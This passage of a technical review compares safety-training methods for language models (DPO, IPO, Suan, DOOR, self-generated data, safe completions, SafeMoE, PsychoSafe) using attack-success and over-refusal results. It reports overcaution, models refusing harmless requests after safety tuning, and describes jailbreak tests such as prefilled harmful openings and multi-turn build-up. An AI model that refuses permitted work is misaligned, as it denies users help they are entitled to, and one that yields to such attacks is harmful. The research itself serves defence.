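Cherednichenko and Klypa compared Suan with three other losses on eight pretrained models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained each model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. An AI judge scored answer quality from 1 to 5 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. The table shows averages over the eight models.

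| Training | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.6% | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 3.72 |
| DPO | 5.6% | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.36 |
| IPO | 22.6% | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.55 |
| SafeDPO | 1.7% | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.01 |
| Suan | 11.2% | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 3.88 |

DPO and SafeDPO were the safest, but they refused many more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Suan refused harmless requests about as rarely as IPO and had at most half of IPO's attack success rate. It still gave harmful answers about twice as often as DPO, so compared with DPO it trades some safety for fewer refusals of harmless requests. For example, Mistral 12B refused 45.4% of the harmless OR-Bench requests after DPO and 3.7% after Suan, while its attack success rate on HarmBench was 6.3% after DPO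 and 11.1% after Suan.

Suan mostly preserved knowledge, with an average MMLU score about 1 point below SFT's. However, Mistral's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 78.7% to 66.8%, a larger drop than with DPO.

The comparison gives Suan an advantage because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings on Llama 3.1, partly with tests that also appear in the final results, but ran the other methods at their published defaults. Their experiment with several values of β on Llama 3.1 is a fairer check, and there Suan had less over-refusal and better answers than DPO and SafeDPO at every value.

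In the same experiment, DPO's answers collapsed at β = 0.01, which made its attack success rate meaningless. With β that low, DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart until the model is very far from the reference model. In Suan, lowering β only weakens the pull towards the reference model, and the preference term still fades once the answers are in the right order.

### Why IPO gave such different results

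IPO was among the safest losses on Falcon 11B, but it improved safety only slightly here. The model family probably doesn't explain this, because IPO also did poorly on the newer Falcon 3, where it only reduced attack success on AdvBench from 40.9% to 26.4%.

A likelier explanation is how far IPO moved each model. Its loss for one pair is

loss = ( [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)] − [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)] − 1 / (2κ) )²

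where the constant κ (kappa) sets the target for the gap. With κ at 0.1, the target is 5 points of log-probability, and with κ at 0.01 it is 50. The cleaners pair starts 10 points in the wrong direction, so a target of 5 would leave the unsafe answer about 150 times as likely as the safe one. A target of 50 would put the safe answer far ahead.

IPO's effect varied widely in other experiments. In Mouiche and Bahi's small model, it lowered preferred answers by only 0.95 points. Razin and colleagues used κ = 0.01 in their refusal experiment and saw falls of 73.4 and 65.9 points. In their one-word experiments, larger values of κ barely changed the probabilities.

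The side effects also fit this explanation. IPO damaged instruction-following on Falcon 11B more than any other loss did, as one would expect from a large movement, but it left answer quality mostly intact on the eight base models. However, the studies also differ in their starting models, data and safety judges, so trying several values of κ on one model would be a more direct test.

### Why safety training acts mostly on the first words

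The gap also doesn't show which tokens' probabilities have changed. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the unsafe answer's entire 27-point drop could come from its first few tokens. In that case, if something got the model past those tokens, the rest of the unsafe answer would be as likely as before.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training largely works this way. They compared the token-by-token predictions of safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with those of the pretrained versions on harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

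A second experiment showed how much an answer's opening affects the rest of it. The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without any further training. Conversely, when an answer already began with harmful text, the safety-trained models continued it harmfully more than half the time.

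*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Once a refusal has begun, a pretrained model already gives high probabilities to the words that usually follow. Training changes predictions less where the model is already confident, so SFT and DPO both act mainly on the first few words.

Their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but probably only to around 0.5, which leaves considerable room for learning. The argument therefore explains a tendency better than it explains why later words change so little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive training signals from more of the answer.

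In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) connect this shallowness to a lack of reasoning. They switched off the parts of two models that best distinguished true from false answers in reasoning tasks. A simple classifier reading the models' internal states could then no longer separate true from false answers, but it still separated safe from unsafe text with nearly 100% accuracy. This suggests that recognising danger needs little reasoning, though it doesn't show how a model will behave once it has started a harmful answer.

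*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens. Its method uses this by having the model begin with a written safety assessment and a decision, which guide the rest of the answer.

### Training recovery from an unsafe start

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) addresses both displacement and shallow training with a method called DOOR, which replaces DPO's single comparison with two goals.

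The first goal is to refuse even after an unsafe beginning. Training attaches the first k tokens of a harmful answer to the query, with k chosen at random, and teaches the model to produce the refusal from there:

recovery loss = −log π(y⁺ | x, first k tokens of y⁻)

The second goal is to make the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model:

unlearning loss = −(2/β) × log σ( −β × [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

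Because the losses are separate, making the harmful answer less likely can't make up for a drop in the refusal's probability. If the log-probability of the safe answer about cleaners fell from −60 to −65, a recovery loss with k = 0 would rise from 60 to 65, whereas DPO's loss could still fall. The push towards the refusal also doesn't weaken as the gap between the two answers grows. Zhao and colleagues add SFT on harmless requests to protect general ability.

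A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for turning back to a refusal, such as "cannot". It identifies them as the tokens to which a model already trained for safety assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. In the first column, the model had to continue from an unsafe beginning, and in the second, the harmful request built up over several turns of conversation.

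| Training | Unsafe beginning | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| SFT with recovery examples | 7.1% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% |

SFT with recovery examples accounts for most of the improvement on unsafe beginnings, and the unlearning loss adds a little more. Zhao and colleagues found that, after a harmful beginning, DPO made the words of a refusal less likely than they were in the original model. DPO's changes were again concentrated in the first few tokens, while SFT with recovery examples changed later positions more evenly.

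Recovery training helped much less when the request developed over several turns, perhaps because the training data contained no such conversations. W-DOOR also raised Llama's refusal rate on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 40.9% to 44.0%, but 44% of the questions in the full test are unsafe, so these figures may include justified refusals.

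## More is Less: whether a model learns safety better from its own answers

Suan and DOOR change the loss, but the effect of a pair also depends on which model wrote its answers. A developer could have the model write both answers, take both from other models, or pair the model's own answer with one from a stronger model. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these options and found that using a stronger model's answers as the preferred ones produced some of the least safe models, even though a stronger model such as GPT-4o usually answers better than a small open model does.

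They used six pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first went through SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. It then went through DPO, with β at 0.1, on 10,000 pairs. The queries came from PKU-SafeRLHF and stayed the same in every run, while the answers and labels changed:

- **Own answers, ranked.** The model wrote several answers to each query. A reward model picked the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one.
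- **Direct pairing.** The preferred answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model or from the human-chosen answers in the dataset. The rejected answer was always the model's own.
- **Mixed pool, ranked.** A reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool. Either the six small models filled the pool, or these six together with GPT-4o and four larger models.
- **Human-labelled pairs.** These are the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. People chose the labels, but other language models wrote both answers.

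GPT-4o then rated the harm in each model's answers to the first 100 AdvBench requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A cruder measure counted any answer without a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", as a success. The table's last two columns are averages over the six models.

| Training pairs | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, average | No refusal phrase, average |
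|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, ranked | 16% | 14% | 54% |
| Pool of eleven models, ranked | 30% | 22% | 36% |
| Human-labelled | 27% | 26% | 74% |
| Pool of six models, ranked | 26% | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's answer over own | 56% | 54% | 77% |
| Larger model's answer over own | 50% | 55% | 85% |
| Human-chosen answer over own | 64% | 57% | 86% |

Training on a model's own ranked answers gave the lowest attack success rate on all six models. The test had only 100 requests, so some of the leads could easily be chance, such as 27% against 30% on Qwen2, but a difference of 40 percentage points could not. The attack success rate counts only answers with the top harm score, but that doesn't explain the ranking. On Llama 3.1, the average harm score was 1.89 with the model's own answers, 2.41 with human-labelled pairs and 3.49 with pairs that preferred GPT-4o's answers to Llama's own. Queries from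 HH-RLHF gave a similar pattern.

General ability hardly depended on the source of the answers. Each model's average score on five tests of knowledge and common sense varied by no more than about 2 points. However, these scores come from separate training runs on general queries, so they don't show how the safety pairs affected general ability. Some individual test scores also changed more than the averages. When one Mistral model learned to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own, it scored 0.37 on MMLU, compared with 0.47 after training on the original general dataset, but 0.50 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 0.39.

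### Learning to recognise the writer

Wang and colleagues think direct pairing gives the model a shortcut. If every preferred answer comes from GPT-4o and every rejected one from the model itself, the model can lower the loss by writing more like GPT-4o, whether or not its answers become safer. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in reward models. In its example, most preferred answers in the training data flatter the user, and the reward model then fails to rank good answers first when they contain no flattery.

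To see how easy the shortcut would be, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can detect only simple differences. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, scoring one group close to 1 and the other close to 0. When both answers came from the model itself, the scores overlapped much more.

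The training loss fits this account. It dropped almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's answers, but fell slowly with the model's own. A DPO loss of 0.01 means a scaled gap of about 4.6 between the two answers, and at that gap the pair has about 1% of its maximum influence on training. If a difference in style is enough to open the gap, the pair can then teach the model almost nothing about safety.

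It is less clear what the difference in style would be. Wang and colleagues tried to remove three candidates, one at a time, from the pairs that preferred a human-chosen answer:

| Change to the pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for preferred and rejected answers | 49% |
| No stray formatting, such as list symbols and "User:" labels | 60% |
| Same relevance score for both answers | 53% |

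None of these changes had a clear effect, and with only 100 requests, even the rise to 60% could be due to chance. The shortcut could still be a subtler feature, or several features at once, since the researchers didn't combine the controls or try them on GPT-4o's answers. Style may also have little to do with the problem, which would produce the same results.

Easy separation is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that models' representations of preferred and rejected answers in ordinary preference datasets mostly overlapped but had clearly different averages, even in models with no preference tuning. The difference was smaller in HH-RLHF, where the labels are noisier. So a classifier may partly be detecting real differences in quality. Wang and colleagues themselves found the lowest attack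 success rates at moderate separability, and suggest that answers which are very hard to tell apart may not differ enough in safety for a model to learn safety from them.

### A label that ignores the answers

Another weakness of direct pairing, unrelated to style, is that nobody compares the two answers. If the model clearly refuses a request for a poison, that refusal still becomes the rejected answer. In the ranked methods, a reward model can mark the same refusal as preferred.

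This could explain much of the table. In the four runs with the lowest average attack success rates, a person or a reward model compared the answers, and in the three with the highest, a fixed rule assigned the labels. The human-labelled pairs contain no answers from the model being trained, yet their average of 26% is much closer to the 14% for the model's own answers than to the 54% to 57% for direct pairing. Borrowed answers can therefore work fairly well when the label depends on their content.

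Human-chosen answers carry a further risk. GPT-4o-mini classified most of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, and preferring such an answer to the model's own refusal would train the model to be harmful. GPT-4o's answers are probably much safer, so the results with them need a different explanation. Rejecting the model's own refusals may weaken its usual way of refusing, and likelihood displacement could then shift probability towards harmful answers.

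A result in Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to compare the two accounts. If the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from two sources, π⁺ and π⁻, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × [π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x)]^(1/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o uses headings in 60% of its answers and refuses in 90%, while the model uses headings in 20% and refuses in 60%. The ratios are 3 for headings and 1.5 for refusals. With β at 0.1 the exponent is 10, so headings gain a factor of about 59,000 and refusals a factor of about 58. The loss greatly exaggerates both differences, and the stylistic one far more.

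In this example, the ideal model would still refuse more often than the original, even though many of the rejected answers were refusals. The fixed labels therefore can't be the whole problem unless training stops well short of the ideal model. A shortcut could cause this, because the headings alone might bring the loss close to zero before the model has learned much about refusing.

Two further runs would help settle the question. Wang and colleagues describe a version of direct pairing in which a reward model chooses between the outside answer and the model's own, but they give no safety results for it. They also give no scores for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether direct pairing made the models more harmful or only failed to make them safer.

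### Harmless answers without a refusal phrase

The two measures of harm differ most for the models that gave few harmful answers. After Llama 2 7B trained on its own ranked answers, 66 of its 100 answers contained no refusal phrase, but only 10 got the top harm score.

Some of the other 56 answers could have been fairly harmful, with a score of 3 or 4. But the average score was 1.88, so the 100 answers together scored only 88 points above the minimum of 1 each, and the ten worst account for 40 of those points. Each answer with a score of 3 or 4 adds at least 2 points, so the remaining 48 points allow for at most 24 such answers. That means at least 32 of the 66 answers without a refusal phrase scored only 1 or 2.

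This suggests that the pairs may have taught Llama something besides stock refusals, such as giving warnings or general advice. Or the model may have refused in words that were not on the list. When asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, it answered that the instruction was "not appropriate for this platform" and that "we" could not help, which a search for "I cannot" would miss. Some answers may also have been irrelevant or empty, and so harmless without containing a refusal phrase.

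The same gap appears in models trained on other models' answers. The older Mistral model gave 3% fully harmful answers after training on the pool of six models and 4% after training on the pool of eleven, but 89% of its answers lacked a refusal phrase in the first case and 14% in the second. The two versions were about equally safe according to GPT-4o, so the source of the pairs seems to influence how a model words a safe answer as well as how often it gives one.

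The top score is not a very exact measure of danger either. For the same request about software vulnerabilities, GPT-4o gave a 5 to three answers that contained no code and only described what such a script would do, for example that it should bypass antivirus software. The experiment's attack success rates probably include many answers that show willingness to help but would hardly help an attacker.

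### Refusals written by people and by the model

A model can also write the preferred refusal itself. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making safety pairs for Index-1.9B-Chat, a model from the video company Bilibili. In one, the preferred answer came from a collection of refusals written by people. In the other, a system prompt made the fine-tuned model refuse, and that refusal became the preferred answer. The rejected answer was the model's ordinary response to the query.

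The human-written refusals raised the refusal rate too far and caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier. Refusals written by the model itself had neither effect, so Bilibili used those. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the high perplexity of the human-written refusals. The model assigned them very low probability, so training had to change it a great deal to make them likely. The paper gives no figures for refusals or forgetting, so the size of either effect is unknown.

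The paper's example pair points to another possible cause. A user asks how to create a harmful computer virus. The human-written answer contains only an apology for being unable to answer for now and an invitation to ask another question, so it would fit any query. The self-written answer explains why viruses are harmful and illegal, then suggests antivirus software and backups. If other pairs follow this pattern, the two methods' answers differ in content as well as in who wrote them.

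The content could matter because a model can come to associate a fixed refusal with a word. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained five versions of a model on answers to the same 256 harmful queries, each time adding a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 answers that contained a particular keyword. Each model became less willing to answer harmless queries containing its keyword, while its behaviour on the other keywords stayed about the same. The label on a refusal about bleach could become associated with "bleach" in a similar way. People could avoid this by writing specific refusals, while a model could cause it by repeating a stock phrase.

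Bilibili's training of Index is consistent with *More is Less* in one respect. As in direct pairing, the rejected answers were the model's ordinary ones, but the preferred answers came from the same model. The model therefore couldn't easily tell the two apart by their source, although the system prompt may have left some traces in the style.

### Own answers without a rejected partner

Supervised fine-tuning offers a simpler test of whether a model learns safety better from its own answers, because it has no rejected answers and so no labels that could be wrong. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used it on models that write out their reasoning. An instruction before each harmful query told the model that the query was harmful and that it should refuse. The model answered harmless queries without this instruction. Llama Guard 3 removed unsafe answers, and the model trained on the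 rest with the instruction taken out.

The idea rests on a simple equation. Let α be the probability that the starting model's answer to a query passes the safety filter, and let π₀⁺ be the starting model restricted to answers that pass. For any source r that produces only passing answers,

KL(r, π₀) = −log α + KL(r, π₀⁺)

The first term is the same for every source. If a quarter of the model's answers pass the filter, this term is −log 0.25 ≈ 1.39. The second term is zero only when r is the model's own filtered output, so training the model on its own safe answers requires the smallest change to it. The method doesn't reach this minimum exactly on harmful queries, because the refusal instruction changes which safe answers the model writes.

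For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the self-written training data had a perplexity of 1.55, or a typical token probability of about 65%. The data from STAR-1, a method that uses answers from a larger model, had a perplexity of 7.35, or a typical token probability of about 14%.

The next table compares the two methods on larger models. Reasoning is the average score on four mathematics and science tests.

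| Model | Source of answers | Harmful, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 38.2% | 0.8% | 74.5% |
| | Own | 9.6% | 2.8% | 77.2% |
| | STAR-1 | 33.7% | 6.8% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B | Before training | 52.3% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| | Own | 27.1% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| | STAR-1 | 21.3% | 12.0% | 64.5% |

Qwen did better in every column when trained on its own answers. DeepSeek was safer when trained on answers from another source, but it over-refused more and reasoned less well. STAR-1 also has only 1,000 examples, so who wrote the answers isn't the only difference.

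Lee and colleagues ran a closer comparison by swapping safety data between two small models from different families, Qwen and DeepSeek, which had written their data in the same way. The DeepSeek model's safety average, which combines harmful answers and over-refusal, improved by 14.3 percentage points with Qwen's data and by 8.0 with its own. But training on the other model's answers consistently damaged reasoning, by 22.6 points in Qwen's case. These results support training a model on its own answers mainly as a way to protect its abilities, and don't show that a model always learns safety best from itself.

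### The case for several writers

An earlier experiment seems to contradict *More is Less* directly. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected answers from twelve models that take text and images, and used GPT-4V to label the pairs. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on about 10,000 pairs from different groups of these models. The second column of results is for requests that also told the model to begin its answer by agreeing.

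| Writers | Attack success, AdvBench | With an instruction to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three safest models | 32.5% | 65.4% |
| Five relatively safe models | 14.8% | 35.0% |
| Five least safe models | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| All twelve | 0.6% | 6.5% |

The researchers credit the diversity of the answers, but the groups differ in safety as well as in number. Pairs from the three safest models contain few harmful answers to reject, and pairs from the five least safe contain few good ones to prefer. The full set has plenty of both. A single model that produced a wide range of safe and unsafe answers might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include one.

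The labelling also matters for the comparison, because GPT-4V judged both answers in each pair. In that respect the set of twelve resembles the ranked pools in *More is Less*, which did far better than direct pairing in that paper. More recently, Wu and colleagues built ContraSafe-VL from nine models' answers, again with scores for each answer, and got a high share of harmless responses.

Mixing answer sources also has some support outside safety. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of a strong general dataset with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself, the model's AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. With weaker preferred answers, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the most useful kind of answer changes as preference training progresses. Geng and colleagues improved an 8-billion-parameter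 Llama using pairs that came entirely from weaker models.

Outside answers may be necessary when a model rarely gives a safe answer of its own. In one test, Lee and colleagues left out the refusal instruction and kept a query only if five answers in a row passed the filter. A query that the model answers safely half the time meets this requirement only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so the training data consisted mostly of queries that the model already handled well. The safety average of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 got slightly worse, from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas with the instruction it improved to 4.5%. The instruction works only if the model can already recognise harm, and Lee and colleagues caution that a base model without earlier safety training may not be able to.

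## Safe completions: answers between refusal and full help

A safe answer doesn't have to be a refusal. In the *More is Less* experiments, GPT-4o gave low harm scores to many answers that contained no refusal phrase. Some developers now aim for such answers. A safe completion gives as much help as is safe, even when a full answer would be dangerous.

Suppose someone asks how to mix household cleaners so that the fumes drive rats out of a cellar. An unsafe answer names the products and the amounts. A refusal says only that the model can't help. A safe completion warns that the gas could injure people in the house, leaves out how to make it, and suggests traps, sealing the holes or calling a pest controller.

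This last answer differs from the unsafe one mainly in leaving out the amounts and adding a warning and alternatives. If a developer marks it as the preferred answer, a model can learn from these differences which details to withhold, how to redirect the person and what the person probably needed, which was to get rid of the rats in the cellar. If the preferred answer is a bare refusal, the model can still learn to withhold the amounts, but not what to offer instead.

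### Which comparisons teach the full order

For the rat question, the informative answer is best, the refusal comes second and the unsafe answer is worst. With s(I), s(R) and s(U) for the scores that DPO gives the informative answer, the refusal and the unsafe answer,

s(I) − s(U) = [s(I) − s(R)] + [s(R) − s(U)]

So two comparisons are enough, one ranking the informative answer above the refusal and one ranking the refusal above the unsafe answer. If training opens a gap of 2.2 in each, the informative answer is 4.4 ahead of the unsafe one, even though no pair compares them directly.

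Other combinations leave part of the order open. If the developer compares each safe answer only with the unsafe one, the labels don't determine which safe answer ranks higher. Scores of 3 for the refusal, 2 for the informative answer and 0 for the unsafe answer fit both labels, so the model may end up refusing more. If the informative answer is preferred in every pair, the labels don't rank the refusal above the unsafe answer, which matters whenever the model can't find a safe way to help.

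The addition also works only within a single query. If a developer takes the informative-over-refusal pairs from harmless questions and the refusal-over-unsafe pairs from harmful ones, the model has to learn to tell the two kinds of question apart, or it may become more or less willing to refuse everywhere. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that tuning a model against over-refusal can also lower its refusal of harmful requests. Ordinary preference data can have a similar effect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on people's votes from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, lowered refusal of harmful prompts by 7 to 9 percentage points on average.

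Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, describes a labelling rule that covers both comparisons. Classifiers scored several answers to each prompt for refusal, policy violations and helpfulness. If either answer in a pair violated the policies, the less violating one was preferred. If neither did, the more helpful, less refusing one was preferred. Unlike SafeDPO, this rule also keeps pairs in which both answers are unsafe.

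Unnecessary refusals fell by 45% from the previous Claude model in the standard mode, and by 31% when the model reasoned at length first. It is unknown how much of the drop came from the pairs, since the two models also differ in other ways. To decide whether a refusal was unnecessary, Anthropic had another model write several answers that were as helpful as possible. If any of them helped without violating a policy, the refusal counted as unnecessary. This method will miss some unnecessary refusals, because the other model may also fail to find a safe and helpful answer.

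A general-purpose reward model might not rank answers in the same order. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people rated 3,840 answers and preferred partial compliance, whatever the user's motive. The reward models in the study favoured refusals.

### OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. In their example, o3 gave a user the technical details of igniting a fireworks compound from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same details in slightly blunter words. Questions like this are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

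The newer training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, is based on the safety of the answer instead of the request. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model reads the safety policy for the relevant topic, reasons about it and picks one of three responses: a direct answer, a safe completion without operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe examples. The model in training then learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy.

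Reinforcement learning follows. One reward model scores an answer's safety, s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = h × s

An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The invented scores below show how the reward might rank four answers to the rat question.

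| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and amounts | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hint about the strongest mixture | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Warning, traps and sealing the holes | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

An answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, a large enough reward can outweigh the cost of a single answer. But the product of safety and helpfulness is less strict about mild violations. In the table, the hint scores higher than the bare refusal, which reverses the "refusal over unsafe" comparison. A refusal with no helpfulness would tie with the full instructions. The reward therefore works best when the model can find something safe and useful to say.

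Yuan and colleagues compared two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones.

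The helpfulness scores cover only answers that a grader considered safe. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2, and partial help or concrete alternatives 3. A one-point gain on malicious prompts therefore mostly means that the model gave advice or alternatives instead of bare refusals, not that it did more of what malicious users wanted.

Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, as one would expect if mild violations sometimes received more reward than refusals. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these extra failures were probably mild. Among unsafe answers overall, the share with moderate or high harm fell.

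GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence of the safety training's effect. On the biological prompts, the controlled model trained for safe completions was about half a point more helpful than the one trained to refuse, and equally safe.

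People judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. The last column shows how often they found each model's answer more helpful than the answer from the model it was paired with. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Answers rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
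| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

All of this is reinforcement learning on scored answers, not training on fixed pairs. The model keeps writing new answers, and the scores show how much better one is than another. A preference label would be the same for rewards of 0.8 and 0.05 as for rewards of 0.8 and 0.75. Both controlled models went through reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares two definitions of a good answer, not two training methods. It gives developers who build pairs a reason to prefer safe completions to bare refusals, but Yuan and colleagues did not test whether DPO on such pairs would bring similar gains.

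### Dialectics of Alignment: learning from unsafe answers

DPO trains a model to move away from unsafe answers. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dialectics of Alignment* that these answers also contain knowledge the model needs to give informative safe ones. They distinguish between unsafe answers, safe but uninformative answers, and safe informative answers. When a factory owner asks how to secretly dump wastewater in a river, a safe informative answer explains that this is illegal and harmful, then suggests cheaper ways to treat or reuse the water.

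Their method, SafeMoE, has two stages and uses no preference pairs:

1. For each category of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF, SFT on unsafe answers trains a small set of extra weights, called an expert. The original model stays frozen.
2. The experts are then frozen too, and a router learns from 800 safe informative answers which two experts to use at each layer for each token.

GPT-4 wrote the 800 answers, which cover four of the harm categories. About 75% of its attempts were blanket refusals, even when the researchers told it to reason instead of simply declining, so they had to keep sampling. Collecting good preferred answers of this kind for preference pairs may also take many attempts.

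With 18 experts, the share of safe answers from a pretrained Mistral model rose from 17.4% to 90.8% across 19 harm categories. The informativeness of the safe answers, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10, rose from 5.6 to 8.1. The model also became safer in categories for which the router had seen no safe answers.

Hashemzadeh and colleagues changed the experts' training data to find out where the gains came from. The table gives averages over the router's four training categories.

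| Training | Safe answers used | Safe | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 800 | 16.0% | 1.7 |
| Ordinary SFT | 8,000 | 74.0% | 6.5 |
| Experts trained on one stock refusal | 800 | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| Experts trained on unsafe answers | 800 | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| Experts trained on safe answers | 800 | 73.1% | 7.6 |
| Experts trained on safe answers | 8,000 | 88.2% | 8.2 |

The experts trained on a stock refusal produced almost only refusals, even though their router learned from the same informative answers. This is consistent with the idea that a model can't learn to give informative answers from refusals alone.

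The case for unsafe data is weaker than Hashemzadeh and colleagues suggest. With the same 800 safe answers, experts trained on safe data were as informative as experts trained on unsafe data. The unsafe data raised safety by about 10 points, which is useful but isn't the effect we would expect from the argument about hidden knowledge. More safe data worked better still, and they accept that harmless material on the same topics might do as well. Their case rests mainly on unsafe answers being plentiful and easy to get.

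Over-refusal stayed low, with the 18-expert model refusing 1.86% of the hard safe requests in OR-Bench, compared with 1.33% for the original Mistral. Hashemzadeh and colleagues also report some loss on MMLU and GSM8K. The harmful knowledge remains in the experts, so anyone with access to the weights could bypass the router and use it. DPO doesn't reliably erase such knowledge either, but it doesn't train separate modules to produce harmful answers.

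None of the variants in the table was trained on pairs. A natural next test would be to arrange the same three kinds of answer into pairs, with informative answers preferred over refusals and refusals preferred over unsafe answers, and run DPO on them.

### PsychoSafe: imitation in mental-health queries

How a model refuses someone in distress can matter as much as whether it refuses. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) based refusals on methods such as psychological first aid and motivational interviewing. Each refusal declines gently, suggests a calming or self-help step, points to outside support and ends with encouragement. The refusals cover suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence.

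The researchers trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 by imitation on 7,019 examples. A larger model added reasoning to each example, but the final answers came from only 14 handwritten texts, so each was the answer to about 500 different queries on average.

On 500 new queries, the tuned model refused every time and referred the person to outside help 99.8% of the time, up from 64.8%. But relevance, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.90 to 3.37. The model treated some factual questions as crises and sometimes mistook victims or witnesses for people planning harm. Its MMLU score also fell, from 84.4% to 80.2%. A detailed system prompt, without training, raised relevance to 4.52.

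Imitation gave the model little reason to fit its answer to the query, because the same 14 texts were the correct answers to thousands of queries. Preference tuning could give it a reason if the rejected answer is supportive but doesn't fit the query. Suppose someone asks what to do for a friend who has collapsed after taking drugs. The preferred answer says to call the emergency services at once, and the rejected answer is a kind, well-written text that invites the asker to think about their own drug use. Both answers are supportive, so the main difference is whether they suit the situation. If the rejected answer were a set of harmful instructions, the model could satisfy the preference label with the same template as before.

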